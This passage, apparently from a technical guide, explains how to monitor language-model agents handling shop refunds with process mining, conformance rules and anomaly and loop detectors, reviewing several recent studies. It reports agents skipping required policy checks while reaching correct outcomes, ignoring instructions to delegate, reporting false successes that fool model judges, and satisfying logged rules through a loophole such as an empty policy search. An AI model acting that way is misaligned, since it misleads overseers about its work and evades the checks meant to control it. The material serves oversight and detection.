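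Asking another language model to read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tried five models as judges, with several kinds of instructions, and measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no combination of model and instructions exceeded 0.65, because confident closing messages misled the judges. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Advani suggests using simple text classifiers to choose which conversations to review, and checking the system's state directly where more is at stake.

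The bank can still return an accepted payment, so the shop should check the ledger once after the payment and again when the bank has had time to settle it. The shop should log the result as a separate event, "refund settled" or "refund returned", with the ledger as its source. An operator can also make further budget depend on the first check.

### Why a run is not a case

Every span already carries a run identifier, but using it as the case identifier in the shop would wrongly split some cases and combine others. It worked for Fournier and colleagues because all their runs repeated the same small task.

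Suppose Ivo sends one message about two orders, one for a kettle and one for clearance glasses, which have stricter return rules. In a single run, the agent finds the kettle order, checks the policy, refunds the kettle, finds the glasses order, refunds the glasses and sends one e-mail. The shop requires a policy check before every refund. Treating each claim as a separate case shows that the agent refunded the glasses without a check. Treating the whole run as one case hides this, because the check for the kettle comes before both refunds.

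Lena's armchair claim leads to the opposite error. In the first run, the agent finds the order, checks the policy and asks for a photo. Her photo starts a second run, in which the agent pays the refund and notifies her. The bank returns the payment because her card has expired, so in a third run the agent pays to her new card and notifies her again. If each run is treated as a separate case, the first looks abandoned and the other two look like payments without a policy check. Treating the claim as the case puts all three runs in one history, with the policy check before both payments. The two payments still look like a double refund unless the shop has added the ledger's "refund returned" event between them.

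The order number isn't a perfect case identifier either, since a customer can complain about a lamp in March and its missing shade in April under the same order number. An operator has to define the case to suit the question, and some choices will remain debatable. In *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that process data show its users which case boundaries are contested. In the shop, events that occur before the agent knows which order a message is about could carry a claim number marked as provisional.

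### Two formats for event logs

For many years, process-mining software has mostly used XES (eXtensible Event Stream), an XML format that became an IEEE standard in 2016 and was revised in 2023. *An object-centric core metamodel for IoT-enhanced event logs* (2025) describes the format's main concepts as event, case and log, together with a standard lifecycle for activities, which lets a log distinguish started activities from finished ones. *Object-Centric Analysis of XES Event Logs* (2025) notes that anyone preparing an XES log has to choose a single kind of case, and every event then belongs to one case of that kind.

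Ivo's e-mail doesn't fit because it concerns two claims. The shop can copy the e-mail into both, but the log then contains two e-mails where the agent sent one, and any cost attached to the event counts twice. If the shop instead treats the customer as the case, the two claims become mixed, and "find order" follows "pay refund", as though the agent had looked for the order after paying. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) uses the established terms "convergence" for the duplicated events and "divergence" for the mixed histories.

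Object-centric event data removes the need to choose in advance. Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023), in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*, define a format in which an event can refer to any number of objects of different types, such as orders, customers and refunds. Each link can have a qualifier, which describes the object's part in the event. Formally, the links are a set of triples (*event*, *qualifier*, *object*). The Novak payment would have these four:

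- (pay refund, "claim", RC-610)
- (pay refund, "refunded order", 51877)
- (pay refund, "claimant", C-1042)
- (pay refund, "payee", C-2217)

A query for payments where the claimant and payee differ will find Marek's refund. It will also find legitimate payments, such as a refund to someone who bought the lamp as a present for the claimant, so a person has to review the results.

OCEL 2.0 also records links between objects and changes in an object's attributes over time. It grew out of dissatisfaction with XES. A 2021 survey of 289 practitioners, researchers and vendors found demand for object-centric data, but a working group failed to agree on a successor to XES after a year and a half, and Berti and colleagues published their own format, OCEL 2.0. According to *An object-centric core metamodel for IoT-enhanced event logs*, it is now the main contender to replace XES.

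If nearly every claim at the shop concerns one order, XES is sufficient and more tools can read it. Otherwise, the shop can store an object-centric log and produce a flat one, by claim or by customer, whenever a tool needs it. *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024) reports that analysts use links between events and objects mostly to discover processes and check conformance, and links between objects mainly for filtering and queries. A shop with little time should therefore record the links between events and objects first. The shop can also convert an XES log to an object-centric one later, but this can't restore an order number that the log never contained.

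### Discovery, conformance checking and variants

With an event log in either format, the operator can use three methods.

Process discovery builds a model of the process from the log alone. The simplest kind is a directly-follows graph, which has a box for each activity and arrows labelled with how often one activity came immediately after another. Suppose that in 1,000 claims, "find order" is followed by "check refund policy" 940 times and by "pay refund" 60 times. Nobody designed the second path. The head of service still needs to open those 60 claims to see whether the agent skipped the policy check, because in some of them it may have checked the policy before it looked for the order.

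Fournier and colleagues applied process discovery to 290 runs of the same sum on a toy calculator made of three agents. The developers had told the "project manager" agent to delegate all the arithmetic and never to use the tools itself, but in most runs it used them directly. Another agent sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum had none, because the model had added some. Fournier and colleagues distinguish decision points, where the instructions provide for different paths, from variation points, where the paths differ only because the model behaves inconsistently. They propose fixing the manager's behaviour by giving it an explicitly empty list of tools. But a discovered model contains only the paths that occurred in the recorded runs. A path that agents take in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 290.

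Conformance checking compares the log with the process the organisation prescribes. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the inputs as an event log and a process model, and the output as a list of deviations, from which one can compute the "fitness", or degree of conformance, of each case and of the whole log. There are three main groups of techniques. Rule-based checkers test each rule separately. Token replay moves markers, called tokens, through a diagram of the process and counts the moves that the diagram doesn't allow. Alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to the recorded one and lists the differences. If the shop prescribes "find order, check refund policy, pay refund, notify customer" and the agent skips the policy check, an alignment reports that omission.

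For rule-based checks, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, define a compliance score in which every rule has a weight:

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the shop gives a weight of 5 to "check the policy before paying", 3 to "find the order before paying" and 2 to "notify the customer after paying". A claim without a policy check then scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. If the shop had given the policy rule a weight of 1, the same claim would score 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Because the score depends on the shop's judgement of how much each rule matters, an operator should also look at which rule the agent broke.

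Variant analysis groups cases that have the same sequence of activities, called a variant, and counts the cases in each group. The shop might find that 700 claims follow the usual sequence, 150 include a photo request and 40 lack a policy check. The analyst can compare the variants' cost, duration and outcomes, but needs some other standard to decide which are acceptable.

### Agent Behavior Mining

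In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to language-model agents. They work at SAP, a business-software company that sells process-mining tools.

Vu and colleagues treat a whole conversation as one case and keep their event model within the structure of XES, so existing tools can read the logs. The model has event types for a user's message, the start and finish of an agent's work, a model call, a tool call, and a handover to another agent. Each event has a technical type and a readable activity name. Depending on its type, it can also include its duration, token counts, cost, errors, and any model reasoning that is available. Most of the agent-specific fields follow OpenTelemetry's conventions.

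Vu and colleagues tested the model on a simulated coffee shop, covering the "order-to-cash" process, from a customer's order to payment. One agent takes orders, another manages stock, a third makes the drinks and a fourth handles complaints and refunds. Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants, architects and managers, received a half-hour briefing and then spent an hour interacting with the agents. These sessions produced 371 cases, including failures that the researchers had induced, such as hallucinations and loops. The participants then explored dashboards of the results for half an hour and filled in a survey.

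Conformance checking showed that the order agent had skipped the `calculate_total` activity. The barista agent had skipped `estimate_prep_time` and then remade an item at a point where the specification didn't provide for it. Variant analysis of 17 otherwise similar orders showed that the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. All 17 orders were completed, so anyone looking only at the result would have missed the difference.

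The 371 cases used 4.29 million tokens and cost $9.82 in total, or about 2.6 cents each. Input made up 95% of the tokens, as expected for agents that resend their history with every call. The order, inventory and barista agents each used roughly a million tokens, and the customer-service agent used 604,000. An operator could use this breakdown to decide where to look for savings, though the figures cover only model use, not staff time or the cost of mistakes.

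In the survey, 78% of the practitioners chose process variants as the most valuable insight, compared with 50% for agent performance and 44% for compliance. The shares total more than 100%, so participants must have been able to choose several answers. 83% reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 72% found the insights helpful or very helpful. Participants named governance and compliance (25%), tool integration (25%) and lack of skills (20%) as the main barriers to adoption.

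These results show that ordinary process-mining tools can find skipped activities in agents' logs. They don't show how often agents skip activities in real businesses, because the cases came from a workshop and some of the failures were deliberate. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old, and a newer model might deviate less or differently. The survey measured perceived usefulness, and its 78% figure represents fourteen of the eighteen participants. Vu and colleagues didn't test whether participants could find violations on their own or made better decisions with the dashboards. Their choice of case would also fail for Ivo because, as they acknowledge, their model treats a conversation as staying on the topic of its first message and can't split it when the customer raises another.

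### Does conformance show good work?

It would be convenient if the head of service could treat a conforming claim as a good one. Two refunds suggest that she can't.

Paul returns an unopened kettle after twelve days. The agent finds the order, refunds €35 and notifies him, but never looks up the returns policy. The policy allows thirty days, the amount is right and the money reaches Paul, so an outcome check passes the claim. A conformance check flags it because the agent skipped the policy lookup. The flag is useful even though the refund is correct. The agent must have relied on something other than the policy, perhaps an assumption about what shops usually allow, and would probably have paid even if the shop had shortened the period to ten days the day before.

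In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call such a result a "corrupt success", meaning the agent reaches the right final state but violates the procedure on the way. They tested three models from 2025 on simulated airline and retail tasks, many of which involve refunds or returns. Depending on the model and the tasks, 27% to 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. GPT-5, for example, completed 79% of the retail tasks, but only 58% without a violation. Cao and colleagues also counted misstated policies, invented details and unanswered questions as violations, so these figures are not rates of skipped checks.

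They used a language model as a judge to find the violations, and gave it the policy and the correct solution. When they checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand, they confirmed about 94% of them. This makes the reported violations fairly credible, despite the doubts Advani's results may raise about using such a judge, but the check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

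The Novak refund is the reverse of Paul's. The claim satisfies all three of the shop's rules and scores 1, yet the money went to a stranger. The rules cover activities and their sequence, but the agent's mistake was finding the wrong customer order. Even a rule that the agent may use only order numbers returned by a tool would not help, since the order database did return number 51877.

Elkoussy and Perez measured both kinds of mismatch. They gave seven models multi-step tasks with simple arithmetic tools and scored rule compliance and correct answers separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but scored only 0.74 on compliance. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 on compliance but was right in only 43% of runs. The tools were artificial, so the gaps may differ in size for refunds. The experiment shows that neither measure can replace the other, so the shop should run both checks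 on every claim.

Yang and colleagues warn that an agent may also formally comply with a rule while exploiting a loophole in the logging. For example, if the shop's software records "check refund policy" whenever the agent calls `search_policy`, a call with an empty query counts as a check. A better mapping would record the check only if the search returned the policy that applies to the order.

### Past practice and the authority to act

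Yang and colleagues argue that a model discovered from an event log describes what an organisation has done, and that this alone doesn't justify the next action. Suppose the log shows that the shop has approved each of the last 2,000 claims under €20. An agent with access to the log might conclude that it can pay such claims without a policy check. But the 2,000 approvals may all have followed a proper check, and staff may have turned away unsuitable customers before they filed a claim.

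Under one proposal, a recommendation drawn from process data should state the proposed action, what it is expected to lead to and how strong the evidence is. It should also set out the conditions for acting, covering both privacy and authority, and leave a record that auditors can follow. The evidence can range from an association in past data to a tested intervention. The authority conditions include which person or organisation allowed the action. For claims under €20, that would be the owner of the returns policy, who could decide to drop the check. The agent doesn't gain that power from approvals in the log, however many there are.

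On this view, an agent can be right to act, wait for more evidence, ask for approval or refuse. Yang and colleagues want benchmarks to reward each of these where appropriate and suggest one such benchmark, but their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its distinction is still useful to an operator. Conformance checking can show that the agent followed the process, but the operator needs the caller and credential records described earlier to show that a particular payment was permitted.

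### A few rules instead of a complete model

A common objection to conformance checking is that agents are useful because they adapt. Vu and colleagues themselves regard variability as intrinsic to such agents, which may legitimately take different paths through similar cases. Suppose the refund agent must find the order and check the policy before paying, may ask for a photo before paying, and must notify the customer afterwards. Eight sequences are acceptable even if no activity is repeated. Checking against a model that allows only the usual sequence will flag the other seven, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

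Elkoussy and Perez's results give the objection some support. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered correctly in 99% of runs but passed only 62% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. Many of those deviations evidently did not make the answer wrong.

The shop can respond by prescribing less. Process designers often use BPMN, a diagram language that specifies the order of activities from start to end. DECLARE, another modelling language, instead lists constraints and allows everything that doesn't violate them. As *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explains, those who carry out the process can then choose the order of tasks freely, provided the result satisfies the constraints. Two types of constraint cover much of what the shop needs. Under a precedence rule, in the wording of *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective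 Declarative Process Models* (2015), B should occur only if A has occurred before. Under a response rule, B must follow at some point after A. The shop could write:

1. The agent pays a refund for an order only after it has checked the policy for that same order.
2. The agent pays only if the order belongs to the customer who made the claim.
3. After every payment, the agent notifies the customer.

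All eight sequences satisfy these rules. The words "that same order" flag Ivo's glasses, the first rule flags Paul's kettle, and the second flags the Novak refund, which no rule about sequence alone could flag.

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case with the example of an agent that must reject late student assignments. An organisation could require the agent to look up the student's details, record them in the database and then send an e-mail. Or it could only prohibit the agent from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The prohibition protects the essential requirement and lets the agent choose the order of its work. However, it does not require a record, so an organisation that needs one must add a second rule.

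The operator can check the first two rules before the payment by adding the proposed call to the claim's history and testing whether the result would break either rule. The third rule is harder to check. In temporal logic it is written G(pay → F notify), where G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point". Elkoussy and Perez point out that nobody can declare such a rule broken while the work is still going on, because the notification may still come. The operator can't declare it broken when the run ends either, because another run may send the e-mail. The shop therefore needs a deadline, such as notifying the customer within 24 hours of the payment.

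People who know the business have to write these short lists of rules, and a badly written rule will consistently produce wrong verdicts. Elkoussy and Perez add that perfect compliance with a harmful procedure doesn't make it safe. If the returns policy is unlawful, the agent will break the law every time it follows the policy. Rules also cover only the faults that somebody has foreseen. None of the three rules above would flag a claim for which the agent searched the policy forty times. To notice that, the operator has to know how rare such a route is among past runs.

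## Detecting unusual routes

A route is the sequence of actions an agent takes in a run. The operator compares it with a baseline of past runs. A route anomaly is a route, or part of one, that rarely or never occurs in the baseline. Forty policy searches in one run would be an anomaly for the shop's agent but might be normal for a legal research agent.

### Rare, forbidden and failing routes

Being rare, being forbidden and ending badly are separate properties of a route, though they are easy to confuse. A route can have all three, but three claims at the shop show that each can also occur alone.

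Nadia returns a coat she paid for partly by card and partly with a gift voucher. The agent finds the order, checks the policy, refunds the card, refunds the voucher and notifies her. Perhaps one claim in 2,000 needs two refunds, so the route is rare. It breaks no rule, and Nadia gets the right amount.

Petra returns a toaster. The agent handling her refund takes the most common route and follows every rule, but the bank returns the payment because her card has expired. The route has failed because Petra hasn't received her refund.

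The following Monday, the shop introduces a rule requiring the warehouse to confirm that returned goods have arrived before the agent pays a refund, but nobody changes the agent's instructions. On Tuesday the agent refunds Omar for his kettle by the old route, without asking the warehouse. That route is now forbidden, although it is still the most common one in the baseline. Omar's kettle did arrive, and he gets the money he is owed.

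Conformance checking would flag Omar's claim, and a check of the payment ledger would flag Petra's. A comparison with the baseline would flag only Nadia's claim, which has nothing wrong with it. An operator who looks for rare routes is therefore assuming that they are more likely than common ones to be forbidden or to fail.

An agent can take an unusual route and still succeed. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, sorted the actions in 347 production runs of a general-purpose agent into exploring, executing, planning and verifying. Only 2.1% of the transitions from an executing action led to a verifying one. Yet all 20 runs containing that transition succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all runs. This is weak evidence that verifying helps, because at the overall success rate, 20 runs would all succeed about one time in five. But it gives no reason to treat this rare transition as a bad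 sign.

Planning, exploring and planning again was the only three-action pattern associated with significantly more failures. It occurred in 42 runs, about one in eight, so a search for rare patterns would have been unlikely to find it. Deng had also written a rule to interrupt long runs, assuming they were in trouble, but disabled it after finding that 97.4% of runs with more than 15 steps succeeded. Software that sent the agent corrective prompts was active in 246 of the 347 runs, so these figures don't show how the agent performs without it.

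### Scoring each transition

The simplest detector needs only the counts behind a directly-follows graph: how often each activity *a* occurred, *n*(*a*), and how often each activity *b* came next, *n*(*a*, *b*). The estimated probability of moving from *a* to *b*, and the score of that transition, are:

*P*(*b* | *a*) = *n*(*a*, *b*) / *n*(*a*)

score = −ln *P*(*b* | *a*)

Suppose the baseline contains 10,000 order look-ups.

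| Activity after "find order" | Count | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check refund policy | 9,500 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Request photo | 300 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| Find order again | 150 | 0.015 | 4.2 |
| Pay refund | 50 | 0.005 | 5.3 |

An expected transition scores close to zero, and each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 to the score. The logarithm is convenient because it turns the product of the probabilities along a route into a sum, so the total score measures how improbable the whole route is.

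The sum is a poor basis for comparing runs, though, because it grows with the length of the run. A hundred ordinary transitions add up to 5.1, about as much as one jump from the order look-up straight to payment. Dividing by the number of transitions corrects for length, but the average can hide the jump. The table compares four invented runs.

| Run | Average score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
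| 3 transitions with probability 0.95, then the jump to payment | 1.36 | 5.3 |
| 39 transitions with probability 0.95 and the jump to payment | 0.18 | 5.3 |
| 6 transitions with probability 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 transitions with probability 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The long run with the jump has a more normal average than the harmless run of six slightly uncommon transitions, but the maximum clearly separates them. The shop should record both the average and the maximum, because the maximum alone would miss the last run, in which the agent wanders the whole time but no single transition stands out.

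The maximum also depends somewhat on a run's length, because a longer run has more chances to include a rare transition. If every transition had a 0.5% chance of being as rare as the jump, 18% of runs with 40 transitions would contain at least one. Comparing a run with others of similar length is fairer.

The program can calculate the score as soon as the model requests its next tool call, before executing the payment. This detector can therefore be used during a run.

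### Transitions that never occurred

If the agent makes a transition that is not in the baseline, the estimated probability is zero and the score is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which turns agents' traces into probability models of their reliability, adds one. With ten possible next activities, a transition not seen after any of the 10,000 order look-ups gets a probability of 1/10,010 and a score of 9.2. If the baseline held only 20 look-ups, the same transition would get a probability of 1/30 and a score of 3.4. The lower score is appropriate because 20 look-ups are weak evidence that a transition never happens.

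*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) adds the constant only to transitions that are possible in the domain. At the shop, for example, the bank can't settle a refund before anyone has requested it. If the log shows a settlement before a request, the operator should first check whether the log is wrong.

ProbGuard also uses the probabilities to estimate, during a run, how likely the agent is to avoid states that experts have defined as unsafe, given its current state. In tests with simulated household agents, sending the agent a new prompt when that probability fell too low reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved about 80% of the tasks completed without monitoring. A shop could define "payment sent, policy unchecked" as unsafe, but the monitor would then be predicting a forbidden route rather than an unusual one, and the shop would need to write the rule first.

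### How much of the route to remember

The simple detector scores each step using only the current activity and the next one, so going straight from look-up to payment scores 5.3 even if the agent checked the policy before the look-up. An agent might also find the order, request a photo and pay without checking the policy. If payments often follow photo requests, the missing check adds nothing to the score.

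Longer sequences would catch both cases. The idea comes from computer security, where Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, found that short sequences of a program's requests to the operating system distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour in several common Unix programs. They collected normal behaviour both by running a program in as many ordinary ways as possible and by recording it in live use. The shop can likewise use test claims or live runs. Test claims can cover cases that customers rarely bring. Live runs show how often each case occurs, but they include the agent's undiscovered mistakes, and the detector will learn a mistake as normal if the agent makes it often enough.

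Longer sequences need far more data. Ten activities can form 100 pairs, 1,000 triples and 10,000 sequences of four. Deng estimates that studying sequences of four would take about a year of records for a single user with ten tasks a day, even with only four kinds of action.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a standard statistical test, the Akaike information criterion, to decide whether a longer memory is worthwhile:

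Δ = −2(*ℓ*₂ − *ℓ*₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Here *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂ are the log-likelihoods of the recorded runs under models that remember one and two activities, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of probabilities each model has to estimate. If Δ is positive, one remembered activity is enough. With ten activities, the two-activity model has to estimate 900 probabilities instead of 90, so it must improve the log-likelihood by more than 810. A small shop will rarely have enough data for that, so it can use the one-step score and use explicit rules for required steps, such as the policy check.

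### Detecting loops

Transition scores are also weak at detecting repetition, such as an agent searching the returns policy forty times for one claim. If the agent normally follows one search in ten with another, each repetition scores only 2.3, less than an ordinary photo request. The run's average score rises, but it rises just as much when a wholesale customer returns forty different products and the agent looks up the terms for each. To tell the two apart, the operator has to compare what the agent asked for and what it received.

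**Identical calls.** *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and returns the same result. The detector ignores differences in formatting and compares each call with every earlier one in the run. It doesn't flag the wholesale customer's searches because their arguments differ. In practice, the software also has to ignore timestamps and request numbers in the results, or no two results will match.

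The definition needs exceptions. An agent that checks every minute whether a refund has settled counts as looping after three "not yet" replies from the payment service, but waiting may be the right thing to do. A second identical payment request, however, needs attention immediately. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags a loop only when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. This tolerates a few retries but misses an agent that alternates between the same two calls.

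In tests of six models on tasks that required many tool calls, Chen and colleagues found that runs with a loop failed more often (59.5% on average) than runs without one (33.4%). Hard tasks may produce both loops and failures, so the comparison doesn't show that loops cause failures. About 40% of the runs with a loop still succeeded, so the operator can't assume that a run with a loop has failed.

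Loops also become more common when the agent's program shortens the history to save space. One small model, Qwen3-8B, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the program summarised older steps. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues deleted only the record of the latest call, and the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. An operator should therefore log when the program shortens the history, because the agent may then redo its work.

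**Near-identical content.** The agent may search for "broken lamp returns", then "return policy damaged lamp", then "lamp arrived broken refund rules". The calls differ, but each returns the same paragraph in a slightly different selection. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) detect such cycles by combining the order of the calls with their content. They distinguish productive cycles, in which each repetition makes progress, from bad cycles, which add nothing.

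Their method has two stages. The first lists all the spans of a run in chronological order, a list they call the call stack, and counts how often each sequence of more than two spans recurs. If a sequence recurs much more often than average for that run, the second stage compares the spans' outputs. It converts the outputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. To save computation, it compares only spans with the same parent. It flags the run if two outputs have a similarity above 0.83.

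George and colleagues tested this on 1,575 runs of a stock-market application. They had already found 57 bad cycles in those runs by examining errors and repeated work. The results below use precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad; recall, the share of bad runs that are flagged; and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
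|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences only | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar content only | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Requiring both signals removed most of the false alarms and reduced recall only slightly. The combination found 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. The thresholds are those that scored best on these runs, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

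Comparing content by similarity caused many false alarms because different companies' price histories had nearly identical embeddings. The shop would have the same problem with order records, since Maria Novak's and Marek Novak's lamp orders differ only in a few important characters. The software should compare the fields of structured records directly and use embeddings only for prose.

**No change in business state.** An agent can also make no progress with calls that differ in both wording and content, for example by checking the order database, the warehouse and the policy in turn without changing the claim. The operator can detect this by counting the steps since the claim last changed in a system of record. The alert threshold must allow for ordinary reading, since even a normal refund begins with an order look-up and a policy check that don't change the claim.

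Some changes aren't progress. If the agent e-mails a customer three times to ask for the same photo, the help desk gains three entries, but the claim is no closer to a decision. The shop should count only changes that settle something the claim needs, such as a confirmed order, a received photo or an accepted payment. Defining those changes takes some work, but they are the best evidence of progress because they come from the business and don't depend on how the agent words its searches.

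Developers can find some loops before running an agent. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, analysed the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one case, the program kept calling the model for as long as the model's responses included web search requests. Hou and colleagues exclude agents that repeat themselves within the permitted number of steps. Code alone can't reveal this kind of repetition, so detecting it requires monitoring.

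### Three learned detectors

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of methods. Some test a run for a fixed pattern, such as the repetition George and colleagues look for. Others learn what is normal from past runs. Learning can capture patterns nobody thought to specify, but it requires suitable examples.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried converting each step of an agent's plan into an embedding, averaging the embeddings and giving the result to standard anomaly detectors. None of the detectors achieved an F1 above 0.69. Averaging hides a faulty step among good ones, just as an average score hides the jump to payment.

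He then trained the embeddings so that a task and a suitable plan lay close together. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of the steps. The final model has two parts. One converts the task into 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers, and reconstructs the steps from those numbers. Training reduces both the mismatch between task and plan and the reconstruction error. A plan is suspicious if it doesn't suit the task or if the model, which was trained on orderly plans, reconstructs it badly. On a validation set, F1 was 0.82 when training on the mismatch alone, 0.75 on reconstruction alone, and 0.92 on both.

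Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 good plans. For the main test, GPT-5 created faulty plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. Trajectory Guard achieved an F1 of 0.88 on plans written as plain commands and 0.94 on plans written as tool calls. Gemini Flash 1.5, a general language model used as a judge, scored slightly higher on the two sets combined (0.95 against 0.92) but took about 600 milliseconds per plan, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard on a graphics processor.

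He also tested it on two outside collections of agent failures and attacks, where it flagged 86% and 92% of the cases. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and these results don't show how often the model raises false alarms. Its F1 score also falls as plans get longer, from 0.96 for those with two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

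*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, all of which a gateway can record. The system works out a hierarchy of tools from normal runs. A tool that others depend on gets a higher level, while tools that appear in either order share a level. The system then splits each route into small units. At the shop, "find order, check policy, pay refund" and "find order, check policy, request photo" might be two units. A claim that combines familiar units in a new way wouldn't count as abnormal.

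A language model next summarises the circumstances in which each unit normally occurs. In the paper's clinic example, the summary might be that patients with knee or arm pain go to the orthopaedics department. For each new run, the system checks whether the units have occurred before and, if they have, whether the circumstances fit. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it follows a familiar route for the wrong reason, which a transition score would miss.

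Liu and colleagues built test data for a clinic and for a purchasing department, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs took unfamiliar routes, and the other half took familiar routes with unsuitable content. TraceAegis's results depended on the language model it used. With DeepSeek-V3, it had F1 scores of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for the same model without TraceAegis. With Gemma-3-27B, the weakest of the five models, TraceAegis scored 0.814 and 0.739.

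Splitting the routes mattered most. When the researchers removed the hierarchy, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with another model, because the summaries then mixed several kinds of visit. In a separate exercise at a technology company, staff tampered with the routes of an agent that looks for security flaws, for instance by making it write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 resulting anomalies.

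***TrajAD*** (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the third system, also identifies the step at which a run went wrong. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs of good and faulty runs. They made each faulty run by altering a step in a good one, usually near the middle, and having a stronger model write how the agent would have continued. The faulty runs included failed tasks, wasteful loops and detours, and agents that carried on when they should have stopped. Because the researchers chose which step to alter, they knew where each of the 31,742 faulty runs went wrong without labelling it by hand.

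In tests on new runs of the same tasks, TrajAD achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the exact step and described the error acceptably in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the untrained model. The general models in the comparison were all small, so the results don't show how well a leading model would do. On household tasks that were absent from its training, TrajAD recognised faulty runs almost as well as a version trained on those tasks, but it located the error in only 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for that version. Its answer would give the shop a useful hint about where to start reading the trace, but the hint would often be wrong.

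The methods differ in what an operator has to supply and in when they can be used.

| Method | Examples it learns from | Labelled failures needed | Use during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition scores | Past runs | None for the scores themselves | Yes, before each tool call |
| George and colleagues | None | Only to choose thresholds | Tested on completed runs |
| Trajectory Guard | Good plans | Only to choose the threshold | Fast enough, but tested on complete plans |
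| TraceAegis | Normal runs | None for learning | No, it analyses finished runs |
| TrajAD | Good and faulty runs in equal numbers | Yes, tens of thousands | Yes, at fixed intervals |

TrajAD is designed to return the agent to the state before the faulty step and have it try again. That works for a draft or a search, but if the check runs only every fifth step, the shop may already have sent a payment. The operator would have to add a check before each payment.

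### Invented failures and real ones

Real failures are scarce and slow to label, so all three learned systems rely heavily on failures that researchers created. Their high scores therefore partly measure how well a detector recognises the particular ways researchers created those failures.

Some of the invented mistakes are rather easy to spot. In one of Advani's examples, a customer wants help with roaming charges and several telephone lines, and the faulty plan includes a search for new applications to download. GPT-5 was instructed to produce steps that were logically inconsistent with the rest. Agents do sometimes take irrelevant steps like this, but the Novak refund contains none. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and offers the two outside collections as a partial answer. Those collections make it more credible that the model detects real failures, but not that it avoids flagging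 good runs.

People reviewed 500 of TrajAD's examples and agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of them and with the error's location in 94.5%. This confirms that the labels are accurate, but not that agents make these errors in practice or in these proportions. TrajAD's method also requires the rest of each faulty run to stay consistent with the error, whereas real agents often recover. In Deng's production data, the agent's error-recovery routine started in 163 of the 347 runs, and 90.2% of those succeeded. A detector trained on few recoveries may flag runs in which the agent has already corrected itself.

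The TraceAegis exercise took place on a production system, so the setting was realistic, but the company's own staff devised the attacks. The bad cycles that George and colleagues studied are closest to ordinary failures because the agents produced them unprompted, although one of the three sets of instructions was deliberately poor. These cycles made up 3.6% of the runs, and F1 reached only 0.72. The lower F1 may be due to the different task, but it is probably closer to what an operator should expect at first.

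The shop can improve on this evidence by keeping the records of its own confirmed mistakes, including the Novak refund, and testing each detector on them before relying on it. Those records should stay out of the training data, or the test will be too easy. The Novak refund took an ordinary route, but TraceAegis might flag it because the gateway's log contains Maria's account number in the look-up request and Marek's in the reply. The language model would first need to have identified from earlier refunds that the two numbers always match.

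## Detecting unusual inputs and judging the alarms

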